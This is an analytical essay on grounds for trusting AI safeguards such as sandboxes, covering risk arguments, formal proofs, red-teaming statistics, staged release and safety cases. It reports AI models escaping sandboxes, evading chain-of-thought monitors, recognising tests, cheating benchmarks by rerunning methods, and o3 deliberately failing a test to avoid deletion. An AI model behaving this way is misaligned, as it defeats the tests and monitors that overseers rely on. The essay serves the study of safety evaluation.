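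Understanding how a safety measure works currently gives much better grounds for trusting a sandbox than for trusting the AI model inside it, because nobody can reliably predict from a model's billions of trained numbers what it will do in a new situation. The claim that a model can't get out because the sandbox has no outside connection is therefore stronger than the claim that it won't try because it was trained not to. The first claim doesn't depend on the model's goals, while developers have to establish the second again for every new model.

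### A machine with no operating history

In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, which would smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. According to some theories that add extra dimensions to space, the collisions might create microscopic black holes. Critics worried that one of these could settle inside the Earth and consume it. The collider had no track record, and the critics wanted to prevent even a trial run.

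In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) first argued that a TeV-scale black hole would disappear almost at once. Stephen Hawking's widely accepted theory predicts that black holes evaporate, and one this small would last roughly 10^−27 seconds. More generally, quantum mechanics implies that a heavy object will decay into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no known law would prevent these black holes from decaying. But nobody had observed a black hole evaporating, so Giddings and Mangano then asked what would happen if they were stable.

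They then turned to the natural record of cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. The most energetic collisions release more than 100 TeV (trillion electronvolts), compared with 14 TeV in the collider. If such collisions produce dangerous black holes, they have been doing so all along.

However, the two kinds of collision would produce black holes moving at different speeds. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so the black hole would continue at nearly the speed of light and might fly straight through the Earth. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, and a few black holes might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. Giddings and Mangano therefore had to work out what would stop a fast one. A black hole with an electric charge would lose energy to the matter around it. The Earth would stop the lighter charged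 ones and the Sun would stop the rest. Both still exist, so charged black holes are apparently harmless. Neutral ones could pass through both, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun is little evidence about them.

Most of these black holes would start out charged. The process that could neutralise them relies on quantum principles like those behind evaporation, so if black holes don't evaporate, they probably keep their charge. So if the first argument failed, the second would be more likely to apply.

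For the remaining case, stable and neutral black holes, Giddings and Mangano used white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to its familiar one. If this distance is below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter during the Sun's lifetime. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars known to be at least a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments covers every possible distance. Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure of a value, they chose the one least favourable to their conclusion.

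Neither the theory nor the record would have been enough alone, because the theory of evaporation was untested and the Earth's long survival was less reassuring than it looked. Giddings and Mangano compared the mechanisms of the old and new collisions and so found out which parts of the record were relevant.

An argument like this can fail because one of its steps is wrong, and outsiders looked for such an error. The physicist Rainer Plaga published a challenge, which Giddings and Mangano answered in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). The argument can also stop applying when the machine changes. When physicists proposed a 100 TeV collider, Sokolov and Pshirkov recalculated the production and capture of black holes in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV* (2016) and considered astronomical sources that earlier work had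 left out. An explanation of why a sandbox is safe should likewise state the level of model capability it covers.

The closest thing AI developers have to the cosmic-ray evidence for the safety of particle colliders is the record of human attackers trying to break out of virtual machines. That record is weaker, and it is good evidence only about models with abilities similar to the attackers'.

### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

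According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke in a talk at Oxford of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that nobody should take such a number at face value, because an expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound, and that argument may be flawed.

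Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, A that the argument is sound, and ¬A that it is flawed. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, and the second is the risk if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose the risk given in a report is one in a billion, but the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the overall risk. The report therefore justifies an estimate no lower than about one in a million, which is a thousand times the figure it gives. The estimate would still be about one in a million if the report's figure were 10^−40.

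A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. In hospitals, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error, even though such errors can kill.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where a flaw can occur:

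- **The theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.
- **The model**, which applies the theory to a particular case. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model.
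- **The calculations.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The probability that an argument is sound is P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C), where T, M and C mean that its theory, model and calculations are good enough. If each of the three probabilities on the right is 99%, the argument has about a 97% chance of being sound.

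Long arguments are particularly vulnerable to errors. Before an earlier collider opened at Brookhaven in the US, physicists put the risk that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than the physicists had assumed, because nobody would be left to observe a destroyed Earth. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger.

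It is much harder to estimate the risk of disaster if an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They see no good reason to assume it is that low and call for more analysis. A physicist could reply that a disaster would still require several unlikely conditions, including extra dimensions of the right size and black holes that never evaporate. That seems a fair reason for a much lower figure, but this argument could be flawed too.

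Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but they say that not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the correction to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the one-in-a-billion figure is correct as stated, the estimate rises to about one in ten million.

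Suppose a developer argues that a model has a one in a million chance of escaping its sandbox during a round of tests. After the failures of 2026, a 1% chance that such an argument is flawed seems generous to the developer. The table assumes that if the argument is flawed, the chance of escape is 10%, unless there is a second barrier. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Case | Claimed risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Risk the argument supports |
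|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original argument | 1 in a million | 1% | 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| More favourable calculation | 1 in a billion | 1% | 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Independent reviewers have looked for flaws | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Second barrier that works differently | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.1% | About 1 in 90,000 |
| Modest claim | 5% | 1% | 10% | About 5% |

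Once the claimed risk is tiny, reducing it further achieves nothing, so the developer should look for flaws or limit the harm a flaw could cause. When the claimed risk is already 5%, the correction hardly matters. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that estimates of the risk of an AI disaster are often far from tiny and must rely on contested expert judgement. The correction is therefore more useful for assessing a developer's confident claim about one safeguard than for debating AI risk as a whole.

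### Mathematical proof

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed using such proofs for AI, in an approach they called guaranteed safe AI. They noted that OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If a full proof can't be obtained, a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation can replace it.

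For a sandbox, the world model might describe the processor, the memory and the network connections. The specification could require that no data from inside reaches an outside address. A specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice is much harder to write, because "harmful" is vague and depends on many facts about the world. People are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible human behaviours and proving that the system is safe for each of them.

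A proof covers only the world model, so its guarantee fails if the model leaves out something important. In 2009 researchers in Sydney proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires, assuming that the processor works correctly. In 2018 other researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read memory they should not have been able to access. A proof that assumes a correct processor gives no protection against such a flaw, even if every step is valid.

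The critics of guaranteed safe AI concentrated on this gap. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that most sciences have no complete set of formal rules from which to build a world model, and that the starting conditions are often impossible to know in enough detail. He expected no strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers worked out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

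Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection, arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. When ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000.

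They also argued that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, an accurate world model must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan. The AI system's world model might also be accurate but in a form that people can't read or check.

The main attempt to put the proposal into practice has since changed direction. Dalrymple directed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British public research agency. Part of the plan was to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that he stopped selecting the team because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was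 now a formally verified firewall.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, confirms in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million moved from training models to building mathematical tools. The original plan was written in the hope of a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. She also notes, much as Hatfield-Dodds had, that as machines do more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

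For now, proof is more realistic for the software around a model than for the model itself. It could remove some flaws from a sandbox, but its users would still have to set it up as the proof assumes. A proof about the rest of the sandbox would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping through the connected package service.

### Design margins

Engineers usually make a part stronger than they expect to need. A cable that can hold ten tonnes and carries two has a safety factor of five. This margin protects against errors that nobody has identified, as long as they are not too large. If the planners of Castle Bravo had prepared for twice their highest prediction, they would have been ready for 16 megatons, just enough for the actual 15. But because they didn't know about the lithium-7, they had no particular reason to choose a factor of two over one and a half.

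Setting a safety margin requires a common scale for strength and load, and some idea of how fast the load is growing. If we could rate a sandbox by the length of task a model can complete, and that length grew by 30% with each new model, the third model would exceed a safety factor of two and the ninth would exceed a factor of ten. At seven weeks per model, a factor of ten would last about fourteen months. The real situation is probably worse, because escaping a sandbox isn't much like breaking a cable. A slightly better model may find one flaw that lets it escape completely.

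Some margins are easier to measure. If a model needs ten hours after its first forbidden connection to reach another company's data, and staff need half an hour to notice the connection and shut the model down, the safety margin is a factor of 20. Drills and near misses can show that the margin is shrinking, for instance because newer models attack faster. There is no margin if staff don't notice the connection, as happened in Anthropic's tests.

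### Limits on the damage

We can also limit the damage a failure can do without knowing how likely it is. If a failure can cause at most £1 million of damage, the expected damage from one test can't exceed that, even if failure is certain. A sandbox sets such a limit, but the limit disappears if the model escapes, so a second limit should not depend on the sandbox. For example, staff can keep real passwords off the test machines so that an escaped model has less to use.

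*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) discusses such limits using the example of RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots share workspaces with people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write some of its software, but requires that faulty code cause less than $10 million of damage. Its plan for meeting this requirement includes a procedure for taking affected systems out of service. Barrett and colleagues examine several doubts about timing. Responding to a detected problem takes time, the agent may become more capable during the period the safety argument covers, and some of the code may already be in robots that customers use.

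A limit on damage is credible only if people can stop the harm or it stops by itself. A faulty robot may meet this condition, but instructions for a biological weapon don't, because nobody can recall them once they are public.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Some measures work for a reason that people understand, but that reason can hold less well as models change. For example, people or other AI systems can check a reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out, for signs of bad intentions. This works because a model needs the text as scratch paper on hard tasks, so it would have difficulty planning something complicated without writing part of the plan down.

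Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on the model needing to write its reasoning down, on the text reflecting what the model is doing, and on readers being able to understand it. Developers can undermine these conditions without meaning to. For example, if training rewards reasoning that looks innocent, a model may learn to leave out anything that looks suspicious. A mid-2025 paper, with several OpenAI researchers among its authors, called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

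OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, reported that the model was harder to monitor by reading its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it shows what Astra can do when asked, which may differ from what it does unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid its reasoning in code. It described monitoring as an additional layer of protection and called for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

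OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. The lower count is evidence of better alignment if the flags are equally reliable for both models. But if the flags depend partly on the written reasoning, it could also mean that the monitors miss more of Astra's misbehaviour. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need cases where other evidence shows that the model misbehaved.

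A change in design could weaken the mechanism further. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that several safety experts were worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

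If a company's rule only requires staff to monitor a model's chain of thought, they can keep following the rule after the chain of thought has stopped being informative. A better rule would specify how much of the model's known misbehaviour the monitors must catch, and what the company will do if they catch less.

### Whether the people deciding understand

All these grounds require someone to understand why the measure should work, and that person may not be the one who approves its use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers used to learn a lot about a system by writing a safety case for it. Barrett and colleagues worry that they no longer reliably do, because developers are in a hurry and AI can now produce coherent-looking documents that nobody has understood.

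One proposal is that companies record their understanding in a form an assessor can examine. The person responsible for a decision should understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and why the company is asking this question rather than another. The record, called an "Understanding Basis", contains the argument, the evidence, and a list of the argument's simplifications, with the reasons each is close enough to the truth for this decision.

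The decision-maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement". For each topic, it has to include evidence that they can follow the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict what would happen if conditions changed, challenge it, and say how it would need to be revised. Proposed tests include defending the safety case without help from AI and responding to a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical mistake. Decision-makers may rely on experts for some parts, but they have to say which parts and why those experts deserve trust. They also record what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it.

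Barrett and colleagues tried this over twelve weeks with a team of four, supported by a research leader and the method's developer. Team members played the engineers and the decision-maker at RobotCorp. They began with a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. The team found that the case depended on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get when it buys the model. Reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, at least a hundred times RobotCorp's limit.

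The team couldn't make a convincing case for using the agent as first planned. They added controls and changed the question from whether to deploy it to whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence. Writing the personal statements also made them admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had worked on themselves.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The company was imaginary, nobody had gathered evidence that the new controls would work, and there was no comparison with a team using ordinary methods. The team devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them. It is also unclear what happens in a large company, where a chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

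A developer could easily try part of the method on the isolation norm. Before engineers attempt to break out of a sandbox, the manager who approves dangerous tests could predict in writing which escape routes they will find and how long staff will take to notice. If the predictions are badly wrong, someone with a better understanding should approve the next test.

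## Trusting a measure because it was tested before use

Engineers trying to break out of a sandbox can strain it more in a week than ordinary use does in years, so deliberate testing is the most direct substitute for a long track record. But a pass shows only that the measure withstood what the testers chose to try.

### Hired attackers

Developers often hire people to attack a measure, a practice security engineers call red-teaming. The developer first decides which version the testers will attack and what counts as breaking it, then gives them access and usually pays for each success. It also has to record how long they worked, because it is hard to interpret a failure to find anything otherwise.

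Suppose the measure has one flaw, and each hour of a tester's work has the same probability *h* of finding it. The chance that the flaw survives *T* hours is

(1 − *h*)^*T*.

If each hour of testing has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, 300 hours of testing will miss it about 5% of the time, so a 300-hour test that finds nothing is good evidence that the measure has no flaw that easy to find. If the hourly chance is 0.01%, the same test will miss the flaw about 97% of the time. Outsiders who then spend 30,000 hours attacking the released product will probably find it, because their chance of missing it is only about 5%.

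The length of a test therefore means little until we compare it with the effort that attackers will make after release. A very easy flaw would not pass the test, and a very hard one would probably stay hidden afterwards, so the most troublesome flaws lie somewhere in between. If attackers spend *r* times as many hours as the testers did, the chance that a flaw passes the test and attackers then find it can be as high as

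*r* / (1 + *r*)^(1 + 1/*r*).

| Attackers' hours compared with testers' hours | Highest chance that a flaw passes the test and attackers then find it |
|---|---|
| A tenth | 3.5% |
| Equal | 25% |
| Ten times | 72% |
| A hundred times | 95% |

This assumes that testers and attackers are equally skilled. A developer can improve the ratio by paying for more testing or by limiting access after release.

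For a sandbox, the attacker is the model inside it, which can accumulate hours quickly. If 1,200 agents work at once, as many as shared the message board at OpenAI, they accumulate 30,000 hours in just over a day. The developer can reduce that total by running fewer copies for less time.

### A safeguard that testers attacked for 1,736 hours

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of such a test. The filter, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads each exchange and blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers recruited through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding people who find flaws, looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected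 model's answer. A method that worked on more than five questions counted as a serious flaw.

The testers worked for an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to discover, but no method that worked on all eight questions. Anthropic also ran the filter in the background on real traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for a version from 2025. This second test matters because a filter that blocked every request would withstand any attack.

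By the rule of three, finding no complete bypass in 1,736 hours is compatible with a rate of up to one per 580 hours. It is also hard to tell how much the filter had improved. Testers had found five serious flaws in the previous version in 569,000 attempts, and if the new version were no better, they would still have had a 48% chance of finding at most one in 198,000 attempts. An older version had 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the chance would be about 12%, so the comparison with the older version is stronger evidence of improvement.

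No one in the reward programme found a complete bypass of the previous version either. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. We would expect this of a flaw with a very low *h*.

Even the number of hours is uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates 4,720 hours for a test of the first version, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on testers' self-reported hours.

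### Planted faults

A sandbox also depends on staff noticing an escape. To test this, a developer can have someone outside the monitoring team stage harmless escapes at random times, for instance by having a program send marked data to an outside address, and count how many the staff catch. If they catch 30 out of 30, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share they miss. The developer could then reduce its confidence in a log that shows no escapes by a tenth.

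Testing a safety measure can expose a weakness that its ordinary record does not show. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Years without a successful attack had not revealed this weakness, because hardly anyone had attempted one.

Planted errors can also show how thorough a search was. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed hiding known errors in a program before testing it. If testers find 15 of 20 planted errors, they have apparently found about three quarters of the real ones too. If they found three real errors, the program probably had four, with one still to be found.

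Both calculations assume that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. But people can plant only faults they have thought of, and OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. Staff may also watch more closely when they suspect a drill.

A planted fault can test the model as well as the staff. Anthropic's pre-release checks now include a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. A model passes if it stops and reports the problem, but it may have stopped only because it recognised that the fault was planted.

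### Replays of past incidents and conversations

To replay an incident, a developer restores the recorded situation from before the harm occurred, puts a new model or monitor into it, and sees what happens. When Anthropic replayed three of its break-ins, it found that the cybersecurity filters for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and that the filters that check autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two.

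A filter that catches only half of such incidents would still have a 12.5% chance of catching all three. The replay is therefore good evidence that the Fable 5 filters would have stopped those particular attacks, but only slight evidence that they would stop the next one. Developers also tend to design new safeguards with past incidents in mind, so a safeguard may do better on the replay than on new attacks.

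Replaying an incident is a less reliable test of a new model than of a filter, because the model may notice that it is in a replay. In the simulated version of Anthropic's worst incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might not have taken those actions on the real internet, or they might have convinced themselves that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

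In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI test a new model on conversations that users had with an earlier one. They remove identifying details, keep the beginning of each conversation and let the new model write the next reply. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. According to The Decoder, the researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they could see any data from its real use, and the method held up.

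Replaying past users' conversations with a new model is a good way to predict how often common problems will occur, because the test cases come from real users and look like ordinary requests. But those users were talking to an older model and may ask a more capable one for different things. A single reply also can't show what an agent will do over ten hours, and very rare behaviour may never appear in the replays.

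### Release in stages

In a staged release, a developer first gives a system to a few users and adds more only if nothing serious goes wrong. The developer should write down beforehand how long each stage will last, which events will stop the release, and who may restart it. For a sandbox, the developer might begin with one copy of a weak model for an hour and work up to hundreds of copies of a strong one for a day.

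The rule of three can be used to decide how big each stage should be. After 1,000 clean sessions, a next stage of 10,000 could still contain 30 failures. A developer that can tolerate only three failures should make the next stage no larger than the first.

Restarts can make a stopping rule almost useless. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 sessions has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-session stage without a failure. If the developer stops at each failure, makes a repair that doesn't help, and starts the stage again, the system has a 75% chance of passing within three attempts. Anyone judging the final clean stage needs to know about the earlier failed attempts.

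OpenAI describes pausing internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after incidents that occurred while only its own staff could use it. It built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It found that improving results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. OpenAI could pause the model because it still controlled every copy, whereas a developer that has published a model's parameters can't recall them.

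Stages also reveal little about delayed failures. Suppose a kind of harm has the same chance of coming to light each day, and takes a year on average to do so. By the end of a two-week stage, staff will have seen at most 4% of the harm the system has caused. They would see more if they waited longer, but few developers would wait a year.

Some failures appear suddenly once a system reaches a certain scale. A trial with five agents might never have produced the message board that 1,200 agents used at OpenAI. An attacker who finds a flaw during a small trial may also save it for the full release, when it is worth more. A rule that stops the release after the first failure is too late if that failure could be catastrophic.

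### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Unlike a car in a crash test, a model might act more carefully because of the test.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a comparison of earlier and later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of training meant to improve its abilities. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI's follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), notes that the share rose even though that stage of training included no alignment tests.

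The researchers also edited the model's written reasoning. The model misbehaved covertly more often when they removed remarks about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such remarks. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) explains that the effect was statistically clear but only partial. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, also asks how far to trust the roughly 80% of runs without such a remark, since the model may have recognised the test without writing it down.

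OpenAI reports a test in which a model is under pressure to falsify a log. Between the end of that training stage and release, the share of runs in which o3 reasoned about how it might be graded or watched fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI was still looking for a way to tell these explanations apart.

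More recent figures suggest that silent recognition is common. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer that counted only the disclosures would have thought the problem was shrinking.

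In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked it up to five questions about where each one came from. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means the model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real use 89% of the time. For each of the three closed-source developers, the newest model scored higher than the older ones.

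These scores show what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they think about unprompted. Li and colleagues also had to correct for writing style, because the model that wrote a real conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. A model that did this in a cybersecurity test would lead its developer to choose too weak a sandbox. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may instead attack more freely than it would in real use, which makes it look more dangerous than it is.

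If nobody can tell in which direction a measure is biased, its result may be useless. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs so often included statements that it recognised the tests.

This problem affects some tests much less. When human experts attack a filter or a sandbox, for example, the result doesn't depend on whether a model fakes safe behavior.

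### AI systems that develop and test safeguards

If models change every few weeks, people may not have time to design a safeguard and test it properly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner examined whether AI agents could do this work faster. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in data.

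For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them in runs of about 30 minutes, and saw their scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues hid one further benchmark from them entirely. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

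That comparison favours the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 methods. When scores depend partly on luck, the best of 150 usually overstates how good the method is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as direct.

The agents sometimes tried to exploit luck deliberately. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these an agent had rerun the same method, hoping for a better score. Human developers do much the same thing when they restart a staged release until it passes. None of the agents' cheating attempts became a reported result.

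The check on general abilities was also fairly loose, since it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by around ten points in several.

Chen and colleagues state that their results cover failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and that these measures are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. The study is therefore encouraging for known problems with good tests, but it helps much less with failures nobody has thought to measure, as cooperation between agents in separate sandboxes was before anyone had seen it happen.

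### When test results expire

Even a well-designed test measures only the systems that existed when it was run. METR ran a controlled trial from February to June 2025 to see whether AI tools helped experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

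METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals included zero.

The second trial went wrong because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Since the missing people and tasks were the ones AI was likely to help most, METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger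 than its estimate. In a progress report, METR (2026) called this kind of trial "now unreliable".

The first result, a 19% slowdown, went out of date within about a year and can't be cited as a fact about current tools. The method that produced it stopped working too. A safety test can also become uninformative if models learn to recognise it or if every model gets a perfect score.

A sandbox test can become outdated even if the sandbox stays the same. If engineers attacked a sandbox for 300 hours without finding a flaw, and a new model finds flaws ten times as fast as they do, their test is equivalent to only 30 hours of attack by the model.

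### Why test anyway

A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by a colleague of METR's researchers, uses the disrupted trial to show how far evidence lags behind AI. The post compares this with climate science, where Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. The author fears that such slow standards of proof could be deadly with AI, but still wants more testing. People who start from very different assumptions can agree on the result of a good experiment, and the author argues that enough good experiments could justify serious technical standards in time.

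A failed test is usually much stronger evidence than a passed one, because a single escape proves that a sandbox has a way out. Even a short test tends to find the easiest flaws, which are the ones most attackers would find. A developer that skips the 300-hour test because it would miss the 0.01% flaw also leaves the 1% flaw in place, and attackers would probably find that one within their first 300 hours.

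## Combining the grounds and deciding under remaining doubt

A developer may have a short record of clean runs, a good explanation of how its sandbox works, and a report of failed attempts to break out of it, none of which is convincing alone. Engineers combine such grounds in a safety case. Even a good safety case leaves some doubt, so people must also agree when to act without proof and who must supply the missing evidence.

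### What goes into a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence includes things like test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. People often leave out the argument. For example, 300 hours of failed attacks by engineers support a claim about an AI model only if there is some reason to think the model would also miss any flaws the engineers missed. Each argument also depends on assumptions, which the developer should write down so that someone can check them.

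Here is part of a safety case for testing one model in one sandbox:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no open route to the internet | Every route passes through a gateway that blocks outside traffic | Network plan, failed attempts to reach outside addresses | The plan shows every route |
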